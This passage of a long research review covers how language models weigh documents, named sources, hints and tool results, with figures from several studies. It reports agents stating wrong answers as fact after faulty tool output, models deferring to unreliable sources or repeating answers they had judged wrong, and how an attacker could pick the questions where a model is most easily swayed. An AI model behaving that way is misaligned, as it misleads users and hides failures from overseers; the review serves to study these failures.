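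Thirteen of 15 open models scored less than that on average. The best, Qwen3-32B, got 28%. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on MEDEC's exam texts, got 42.3%. F1, the usual measure for such tasks, combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. It hides the problem because, with equal numbers of good and bad notes, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 but never gets a pair right.

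GPT-5 mini got fewer pairs right than it would have if its verdicts on the two notes were independent. In that case, its score would be the share of bad notes it flags times the share of good notes it clears, or 47.1%. Every open model also fell short of its own figure on every dataset. This is probably because a verdict depends partly on what the two notes share, so a puzzling case looks suspicious with or without the error.

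When a model flagged both twins on MEDEC, it quoted the altered sentence as evidence against the bad note in about 70% of cases, and often quoted the corresponding sentence against the good note too. So these models can tell where an error would matter, but fail to judge whether one is there. The quoted sentences are still useful to a human reviewer with time to read them, though less so if the models quote one from nearly every note.

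### How far a figure can stray

The models tested on MEDEC were told to look for errors. In ClashEval, the 2024 study with the olanzapine question, Wu and colleagues only told models to use a document to answer a question, so any checking the models did was unprompted.

The study used 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. For most of the numerical answers, the researchers multiplied the figure in the document by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names to three increasing degrees, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

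Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their prior answer. This is roughly the check for impossible values, which the models make without being asked. It works best on errors that a human would also catch, such as a tenfold overdose rather than a dose that is 50% too high.

| | Adopted a false document when the prior answer was right | Adopted a correct document when the prior answer was wrong |
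|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |

Claude Opus was much more resistant to false documents and at least as willing to learn from correct ones, so the two abilities need not trade off.

Models were also less likely to adopt a record's answer when they were more confident in their own, but the effect was smaller than it should have been. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned to the words of its prior answer. For every ten points of extra confidence, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At that rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by at most 45 points. Under Bayes' rule, a model that is really 99% sure of its answer should change it only when given very strong evidence. However, a model's word probabilities are not well-calibrated estimates of whether its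 answer is right, which may partly explain why the effect was so small.

The researchers turned this into a simple correction. A program gets one answer with the document and one without, ranks each answer's probability among other answers produced the same way, and keeps whichever ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

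ClashEval also contains an unintended impossible value. One of its published examples lists 49.45 seconds as the correct answer for the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating, which would require an average speed of more than 700 km/h. GPT-4o gave the same figure without any document.

### Firm and brittle knowledge

A model that checks a record against its own knowledge needs to estimate how firm that knowledge is. Asking it the same question many times and checking whether the answer changes can overstate this firmness. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

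They proposed looking at neighbouring facts instead. A model that really understands methotrexate would give "weekly" as the schedule for arthritis, and would also be right about why doctors prescribe folic acid with it and what happens to people who take it daily. The neighbour-consistency score for a fact is

$$S = p^{*}\times\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_m\right)^{1/m}$$

where *p*\* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same for *m* neighbouring questions. If a model is always right about the main fact, and right 100%, 90%, 90% and 50% of the time about four neighbours, the score is about 0.80. A single neighbour that it never gets right brings the score to zero.

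The researchers built 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each and tested four models of roughly 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested each model only on facts it had answered correctly every time. They then showed the model either wrong answers from other supposed agents or a text that attached true details to the wrong person or thing. The text was attributed to a source, which ranged from a friend to an academic paper. In milder versions, the agents or texts only discussed a similar person or thing and made no false statements.

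| Model | Drop in accuracy under peer pressure, top 35% of scores | Bottom 35% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Consistent neighbours predict resistance in all four models. But even the facts with the best scores lost between 11 and 19 points, so the score is useful as a warning, but a good score does not guarantee resistance. Scoring a fact also requires an answer key for the neighbouring questions, which limits the method's use on questions nobody has prepared for.

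Asking a model to reason before answering had mixed effects. It increased the drop for Qwen2.5's low-scoring facts from 25.7 to 31.6 points. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn worked better, cutting Qwen3's drop from 28.8 to 16.0 points.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it hadn't known, teaching it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. When that text was misleading, its accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But the tests included only misleading text, so a model that ignored all documents would get full marks. The researchers accept that the same training could make a model keep a false belief despite evidence that would correct it. A model trained this way on a dosing rule could keep giving the old rule after it changes, even when shown the new one.

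### Logs and tool results

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database or a file reader and using what they return. Each result is a record, and the agent usually acts on it without a human reading it first.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tampered with one tool result in each of many simulated tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. Some results became explicit errors, such as timeouts. Others kept their normal form but had false content, either a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with false content.

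The second figure overstates how well the models did, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing. Some of those problems were real, since the simulated tools produce errors of their own. Versions of the models that reason at length before acting flagged faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions.

Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. This seems to conflict with an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, summarised by Kraishan, in which a short warning helped models catch a faulty calculator. The difference in tasks may explain this, because a model can redo a sum but has no way to recalculate somebody's account balance.

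In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks on real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of fault. Over 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

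| Fault | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because that fault left the data unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred. In 91% of the runs where a tool did return degraded or garbled data, the agents repeated the call at most once. Even DeepSeek-V4, which had the best overall record with 5.5% of its runs ending in a false answer, gave false answers in 27.2% of runs with incomplete data.

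The researchers then added a monitor, a stronger model that watched the agent and could send it back to try again. Ordinary code also checked whether the figures in each final answer appeared in the tool results, and recalculated any totals, before the answer was accepted. Right answers rose to 56.3% and false ones fell to 10.8%. But the code compares the answer only with what the tools returned, so the $32,000 would pass because it is the correct sum of half the rows. Catching that error requires the expected number of rows, for example from a row count that the database reports separately.

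### Errors that leave no mark

Line 7 of the chart, with its 2.5 mg of bisoprolol instead of 5 mg, passes every check. It contradicts nothing, many people take that dose, and the number is possible. Bayes' rule shows why more medical knowledge would not help. With *r* again for the source's reliability, let π(*v*) be the share of patients whose true value is *v*, and *e*(*v*) the share of wrong entries that come out as *v*. The probability that an entry of *v* is right is then

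$$\frac{r\,\pi(v)}{r\,\pi(v)+(1-r)\,e(v)}$$

For a potassium of 41, π(*v*) is zero, so the entry is certainly wrong. For the bisoprolol, suppose that 30% of patients on the drug take 2.5 mg and that 30% of wrong entries are also "2.5 mg". The two 30% figures cancel, leaving *r*, so a reader who trusted the chart at 99% before reading the line should still trust the line at 99%. Checking an entry's content can help only when wrong entries follow a different pattern from correct ones.

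General knowledge contributes only π(*v*), the range of values among patients like this one. It doesn't include this patient's dose, which was in no textbook or website that the model saw in training. The same is true of last night's pressure reading from one pump. ClashEval's news questions were close to this case. GPT-4o answered 9% of them correctly without the article, so it had almost nothing to compare a false figure with.

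MEDEC can't measure how common such errors are, since its hospital notes contain only errors that contradict the rest of the note. Fox and colleagues give some idea by having models compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, averaging 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The models applied a strict standard, and a good note may leave things out on purpose. But many of the differences would be invisible to anyone who had only the note.

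In the larger of these two collections, more than half of all differences were missing facts, which are hard to find even with the transcript. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes, one complete and one with a planted flaw, and had eight versions of a model-based checker score each note against the transcript. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% (guessing would give 50%) when it was an omission.

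A model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With a single prompt covering both steps, a model flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This method requires the transcript. For line 7, the equivalent would be the pharmacy's dispensing record or the label on the patient's box of tablets.

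## From a judgement of reliability to a change of answer

When a chart gives the wrong dose and nothing else in it shows the error, a reader can only judge how far to trust the chart. AuthorityBench found that models rank websites by standing fairly well. That helps only if a model also changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, which is a separate ability.

### Learn2Discern

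Ashkinaze and colleagues built a test of this ability, Learn2Discern, with 4,248 questions that have numerical answers. The questions come from trivia, common facts, real web searches, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Many are too obscure for a model to have memorised, such as what share of Americans in 1973 thought of God as a judge. The sources are 132 news sites, with 22 for each combination of high, medium or low popularity and high or low reliability. The reliability scores combine several well-known sets of ratings.

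Each trial has two turns. *A*₁ is the model's first answer, and *A*₂ is its answer after the researchers tell it that a named site gives the figure *C*. *C* is the true value *T* multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers pair claims and sites independently, so in this test the good sites are wrong as often as the bad ones.

The researchers propose three rules, which they call axioms. The first two are source discernment and truth discernment. The third is that a model should keep an answer that is already correct when a claim conflicts with it. They measure the first two with rank correlations, written ρ, which run from −1 to 1:

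$$\text{source discernment}=\rho\big(|A_1-A_2|,\;R\big)$$

$$\text{truth discernment}=\rho\big(|A_1-A_2|,\;|A_1-T|-|C-T|\big)$$

Here *R* is the site's reliability, and the last expression measures how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. In the olanzapine question, where the first answer was 20 mg and the truth was 30 mg, the page's 45 mg scores −5 and a page giving 36 mg would score +4. The measure for the third rule, correct defence, is the share of correct answers that the model keeps when given a false claim.

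In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, 93% agreed with each of the first two rules and 84% with the third. The third is the most doubtful as a rule for reasoning, because a model doesn't know which of its answers are correct. A model that is 55% sure of a correct answer should give it up when a very reliable source disagrees.

The study tested thirteen models across about 670,000 trials. These figures seem to combine results from the plain question and four more elaborate prompts, judging by the margins of error.

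| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
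| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

Source discernment was close to zero in every model. The measure makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because it compares raw changes across very different questions. An answer about a country's population can change by millions and an answer about a spider's legs by two, whatever the source, so even a perfectly discerning model would score well below 1. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of pairs, with ties counting as half. Even if half the pairs were ties, the more reliable site would have produced the larger change in only about 54% of the rest.

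One would expect a model that copies most claims to have negative truth discernment, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, because the wildest claims would move its answers furthest. Larger and newer models generally did better on truth discernment and correct defence, but not on source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

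Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, though both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

Models also made the best use of claims on subjects they already knew. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of first answers had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratio of good changes to bad ones. This is a problem if documents are meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

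### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model may show low source discernment because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well but fails to act on its judgement. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again.

The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so the ratings were often wrong but still quite informative. With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 when calculated from the expert scores and 0.46 when calculated from the models' own ratings. The models therefore changed their answers more for sites they had rated highly, but much less consistently than they could have.

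The correlation of 0.46 probably overstates how much the models' ratings of a site affect their answers. The prompt shows the claim before it asks for the rating, so a model that finds a claim absurd may give the site a low rating and keep its own answer without having judged the site. If expert scores affected the answer only through the model's rating, their correlation with the change of answer should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual figure is less than half that, which is some evidence of this problem.

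The rating prompt was one of four that the researchers compared with the plain question.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Reason before answering | Improved two of the truth-related measures |
| Reliability | Rate the site, then change the answer a lot, moderately or very little | Improved source discernment |
| Bayesian | Combine the earlier answer with the new evidence, weighted by the site's reliability | Improved source discernment, but lowered truth discernment |
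| Defence | First decide whether the original answer was right | Improved correct defence |

The Bayesian prompt describes the right method, but it made models change their answers too much and abandon more of the correct ones. A model can follow the instruction to "update significantly" for a good source without working out how large the update should be. Each of these prompts adds only a few sentences, so a developer loses little by trying one, but a source discernment of 0.089 is still very low.

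### Is it only hearsay?

In these trials, a user tells the model what a website said. The user may be mistaken or lying, so a sensible model might give the report little weight whichever site the user names. If so, the low scores would reflect caution about the user.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by changing the second turn. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a search result. They ran 2,000 trials of each with two models, and source discernment did not change.

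| Model | User's report | Verified by search | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. Both models are the smaller versions in their families. A simpler reply to the objection is that a model that distrusted every user's report equally would make smaller changes, but it could still make its largest changes for the best sites, and that would show up in a rank correlation. The models were also not especially cautious, since they changed their answers in just over half of all the main trials.

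### A professor, a friend and a dog

Learn2Discern can show that one source influences a model more than another, but not whether either influences it by the right amount. Guo and colleagues measured the amount of influence in three small reasoning models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B). For each model, they took 800 four-option exam questions and picked one option from each, right or wrong. They added a line saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought this option was the answer. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers ran every version 200 or 500 times to estimate the probability of each answer.

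All three sources raised the probability of the option they named, and the dog raised it about as much as the friend did. In one case, SmolLM3's reasoning included the sentence "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

The right size for these shifts comes from the benchmark for four-option questions, which assumes that a source with accuracy *r* spreads its errors evenly. Suppose it names option X. The chance of this was *r* if X is right and (1−*r*)/3 if another option is, so the log of the likelihood ratio is

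$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

Run backwards, the formula gives the accuracy that would justify an observed shift.

| Source of the hint | Qwen's mean shift | Accuracy that would justify it | Gemma's mean shift | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 94% | 3.42 | 91% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 79% | 2.08 | 73% |
| "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" | 0.44 | 34% | 0.44 | 34% |

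Qwen therefore responded to the dog as if the dog answered 79% of exam questions correctly. Even the malicious actor's choice of X moved both models slightly towards X on average, although it should count as evidence against X.

A professor's true accuracy on these questions is unknown, so the researchers also tried stating the accuracy. They told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was correct with a given probability and was otherwise equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. They used 200 questions per model.

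| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

As a source's reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log-odds rises by 5.89. Qwen's shift rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. At 95%, Qwen's shift is almost exactly right, so testing only reliable sources would not have revealed a problem. But at 25%, where the correct shift is zero, Qwen's log-odds rose by 2.70, enough to raise an option's probability from 50% to 94%.

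These models can move away from an option when the prompt is direct enough. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Perhaps the models fail to work out that a source with 5% accuracy is evidence against its own answer. That would explain the results below 25%, but not the result at 25%, where the models only need to recognise that the predictor is guessing.

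Warnings reduced the hint's influence but did not eliminate it. The researchers put the hint inside a mock web page and added a sentence saying that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. In Qwen, the professor's influence fell from 3.67 to 1.71 and the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma, both fell by about 1.5, to 2.1 for the professor and 1.6 for the dog.

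### The shape of the change

Although the shifts are the wrong size, they have a simple form. A hint multiplies the odds of the option it names and leaves the proportions among the other options roughly as they were. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt. If π(*j*) is the probability of option *j* without a hint, and the hint names option *i*, then

$$\pi_{\text{hint}}(j)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(j)\,e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j=i\\ \pi(j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

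Suppose a model gives four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the dog backs the last one. Qwen's average shift of 2.40 raises the 10 to about 110, and dividing each number by the new total of about 200 gives 20%, 15%, 10% and 55%. Fitting one such shift to each question and source removed between 95% and 99% of the difference between the answers with and without the hint, by the researchers' main measure.

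This is exactly the form that Bayes' rule gives for a source whose errors are evenly spread. The shift was also about the same, on average, whether the model initially gave the option a low or a high probability, as it should be. But these models lack a sensible value of Δ for each source.

The value varied a lot between questions, mostly in the same way for every source. When the dog had a strong effect on a question, the friend usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. This could help an attacker. Among the questions where the hint named a wrong option, Guo and colleagues used the friend's hints to pick the 20% on which Qwen seemed most easily swayed. On these, the malicious actor raised the chance of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 on a random selection.

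### A possible origin in reward training

Guo and colleagues suggest that models may acquire this habit when developers reward them for going along with users. Suppose training gives a reward *R* whenever the model picks the hinted option, and a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model. The model then scores highest by adding *R*/β to the hinted option's log-odds. That amount is the same whether the hint comes from a professor or a dog, because the reward does not depend on the source.

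The influence of a hint after training then has three parts:

$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

*A* is the original model's response to the hint. *B* is what training adds to the option's log-odds when the hint is present, ideally *R*/β. *C* is what training accidentally adds to the log-odds when there is no hint. We subtract *C* because Δ compares answers with and without the hint.

To test this, they trained a tiny model on 800 invented questions with two sources. One source was correct about 47.5% of the time and the other was pure noise. The model first learned to give the noise no weight. After it was rewarded equally for following either source, the noise moved its answers substantially, though the better source still moved them more. Qwen and Gemma behave similarly, giving every source a large fixed bonus and a modest additional one that depends on its quality.

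The evidence for this origin is suggestive at best. The researchers chose which stage of training to analyse because its curves looked like those of the real models. They don't have the intermediate versions of Qwen or Gemma that would show when the habit appeared, and they say the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Expert endorsement

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. They too added a one-line endorsement to each multiple-choice question, but gave the endorser one of four ranks. For medical questions, these ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The table gives the change in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of the questions in the medical exam set MedQA correctly without any endorsement.

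| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, and they found a similar gradient in most of the other models. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident in its wrong answers. But a physician's opinion on a medical question deserves more weight than a student's, so a model with good source discernment should show such a gradient. Whether it is too steep depends on how often such physicians are right.

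The top row is stranger, because the model did worse when the student backed the right answer than when the student backed a wrong one. So did two of Google's Gemma models. They seem to have moved away from whatever the student said. With four options, that makes sense only if first-year students are right less than 25% of the time. This is the opposite of the mistake Guo and colleagues found with the dog.

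A difference in method may be part of the reason. Mammen and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models write any reasoning, so their conclusion that reasoning models are no safer doesn't show that reasoning fails to help.

They also weakened the effect by changing the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity on correct answers written in the style of an expert and in the style of a novice, and took the average difference. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity brought accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. None of those expert-style and novice-style answers mentioned anyone's rank, so the model apparently represents expert style and expert titles in a similar way. They report results only for wrong endorsements, and the same subtraction might also remove the 38-point gain from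 a physician's correct endorsement.

### Track records

A record of past forecasts is more direct evidence of a source's accuracy than a title. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models such a record. The largest or newest of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, are much more capable than the small models that believed the dog, though GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since.

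In Guan's third study, two villagers, Oren and Teo, predict a river's level each week. The prompt lists their forecasts and the outcomes for 20 weeks, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. The model then rates from 0 to 100 how likely a new claim is to be true, once when Oren endorses it and once when Teo does. The figures below are the differences between the two ratings.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause of a village event | Spiritual cause of the same event |
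|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Someone who starts with no opinion of the forecasters should think the next forecast is about 86% likely to be right after 18 successes in 20, and 50% likely after 10 in 20. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the difference in the first column should therefore be roughly 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's difference is very close to that, and GPT-5's is about half that.

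GPT-5's shortfall looks like a mistake in judging the source. When asked how many weeks the better forecaster had got right, it said about 14 on average. A forecaster who was right in 14 of 20 weeks deserves a lead of about 20 points, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 gave him. So GPT-5, which was running with minimal reasoning, misread the record but then used its own reading well. In Learn2Discern, the same model had a source discernment of 0.03. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a list of successes and failures in the prompt makes the gap between two sources obvious, while the model has to recall a news site's reputation from its name.

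The other columns test whether the models apply a record of river forecasts to other subjects. The villagers disagree, for example, about whether a summer fever comes from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Llama hardly used the record outside river forecasts. DeepSeek and GPT-5 gave it as much weight on fevers as on the river, which seems generous, since reading water levels requires no knowledge of disease. Five of the six models gave it weight on natural causes and almost none on spiritual ones.

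That could be because the models already rated spiritual claims near zero, leaving an endorsement little room to raise or lower the ratings. Guan therefore told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap disappeared in Qwen but remained in the other four models that had shown it, though only narrowly in DeepSeek. Those four apparently, and reasonably, treat river forecasts as weak evidence of knowledge about spirits.

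A forecaster's account of his method also mattered. When the better forecaster said he was guided by a river spirit rather than a marked post in the water, his lead on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points in every model. In GPT-5 it fell from 11.5 to −4.7. The prompt still included his 18 correct forecasts, which are better evidence of his accuracy than his explanation of it, though the explanation may fairly count against him on other subjects.

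### Giving an answer one has just rejected

Kawada and Kellis found the widest gap between judging a claim and acting on the judgement. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each problem, they used separate prompts to test whether the model could solve it, whether it could tell that a proposed answer was wrong, and whether it used that answer when a tool or a user supplied it.

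Some of the problems were logic puzzles, where the task is to assign true or false to several statements so that every condition holds. A proposed solution is easy to check by going through the conditions. When a model had correctly rejected a solution in the checking prompt and then received that solution as somebody's answer, the model adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. On some science problems the figure reached 99.4%.

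A model may give an answer it has judged wrong partly because it has no better one. Models can often check solutions they couldn't find themselves, and a model that has to answer loses nothing by giving a bad solution. But it could at least mention that the answer is wrong. In one of the Llama models, the researchers could read the verdict "invalid" from the internal activity, but strengthening or weakening that signal barely changed the final answer. The same intervention did change the answer in a Gemma model.

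The arithmetic problems show what happens to a model's own opinion. Let the prior log-odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. To a good approximation, the log-odds after the proposal were

$$w\times(\text{prior log-odds})+\text{a shift due to the evidence}$$

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1, so that the model's own opinion counts in full. In nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was always lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. For Llama 3.1 8B, *w* was 0.11 for a tool and 0.51 for a user. If that model at first favours the correct answer by 100 to 1, those odds fall to about 10 to 1 when a user gives an answer, and to less than 2 to 1 when a tool does, before the evidence itself is counted.

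Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found a *w* of about 1 in their three models. The two results are hard to compare because Kawada and Kellis compared different proposed answers to the same sum and read the probabilities directly, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different exam questions and counted the answers that models gave after reasoning. Reasoning may make a model more likely to return to its own opinion, but neither experiment tested that.

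Users persuaded all nine models more often by attributing an answer to a tool ("my calculator showed") than by stating it as their own belief ("I believe the answer is"). The typical difference was 18 percentage points.

How much trust is right also depends on who is listening. On sums that a model could almost never solve, a wrong answer close to the true one raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably by pointing it to the right region. On sums that it always solved unaided, the same kind of hint cut its accuracy to 40.8%. Kawada and Kellis derive the accuracy that a source must exceed to be worth consulting:

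$$\bar r=\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

*G* is the model's accuracy without a suggestion, *P*⁺ is its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and *P*⁻ is its accuracy after a wrong one. The formula holds when *P*⁺ is greater than *P*⁻.

Whether DeepSeek was wrong to defer to the physician depends on how often the physician was right. With *G* = 54.3%, *P*⁺ = 92.4% and *P*⁻ = 18.7%, the threshold is about 48%, so deferring improved the model's accuracy if the physician was right more often than that. The first-year student could not have helped, however accurate, because the model did worse than on its own even when the student was right.

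## Several records that agree, conflict or copy each other

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has had a tetanus jab in the last ten years, and thinks yes and no equally likely. The vaccination register, which is right 90% of the time, lists a jab. The patient's son and daughter, who are each right 60% of the time, both say there wasn't one. (These figures are invented.) Counting each source equally gives two to one against a jab.

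Bayes' rule gives the opposite answer. The register's entry multiplies the odds of a jab by 0.9/0.1, and each child's answer multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. If the three make their mistakes independently, the odds are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4$$

to one, a probability of 80%. It would take six independent relatives of this kind to make "no" the likelier answer.

Now suppose the daughter only repeated what her brother told her. Once he had said no, she would have said no whether or not there was a jab, so her answer adds no evidence and we leave it out of the product. The odds become 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the probability rises to about 86%. It would stay the same if a dozen cousins also repeated what the son said. The son and daughter could also share a mistake without either copying the other, for example if both heard it from their mother.

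Often a reader can't tell whether a second report is a copy. Let *c* be the probability that it is. With *T* for the claim and *E* for a report that supports it, the second report's likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,P(E\mid T)}{c+(1-c)\,P(E\mid \text{not } T)}$$

which can never exceed 1/*c*. In the methotrexate example, a second, independent entry of "daily" raised the probability from 17% to 97.5%. If there is a 10% chance that the second clinician copied the first, the second entry's likelihood ratio drops from 198 to about 9.5 and the probability reaches only 65%. At an even chance of copying, it reaches 28%. A slight suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of a strong confirmation.

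### Copied-forward text in charts

Hospital notes often copy each other, because doctors and nurses start new notes by pasting in old ones, a habit called copying forward. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program marked a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates. That is probably an underestimate, because the program missed paraphrases, though shared templates may have inflated the figure a little.

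Of the duplicate text, 45.9% came from a note by someone else, so a different name at the bottom of a note is weak evidence of a second opinion.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, since the collection starts in 2015 and the earliest notes had few predecessors to match. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* by using a hospital system's log of where each character in a note came from, and they found a similar trend. In one intensive care unit, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

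One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with test results, drug records and signed orders, and found errors in 149 of the notes. Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions, 28% contradicted the other records, and 11% were out of date. One note contained a copied sentence stating that a patient's oxygen reading had "improved today" and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. After somebody first wrote that sentence, the reading worsened and the team restarted the drug. The reviewer didn't check the typed text, so the study can't show that copied text is less accurate. Of the three types of error, only outdated statements became more common as the copied share of a note rose.

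A copied line can still be some evidence, because a doctor may have reread it, checked it with the patient and left it in place. The text doesn't show whether that happened. But a program can find identical passages and show a model each one only once, with the date and author of its first appearance. In the dobutamine note, that date would have shown that "today" was wrong.

### Reputation against repetition

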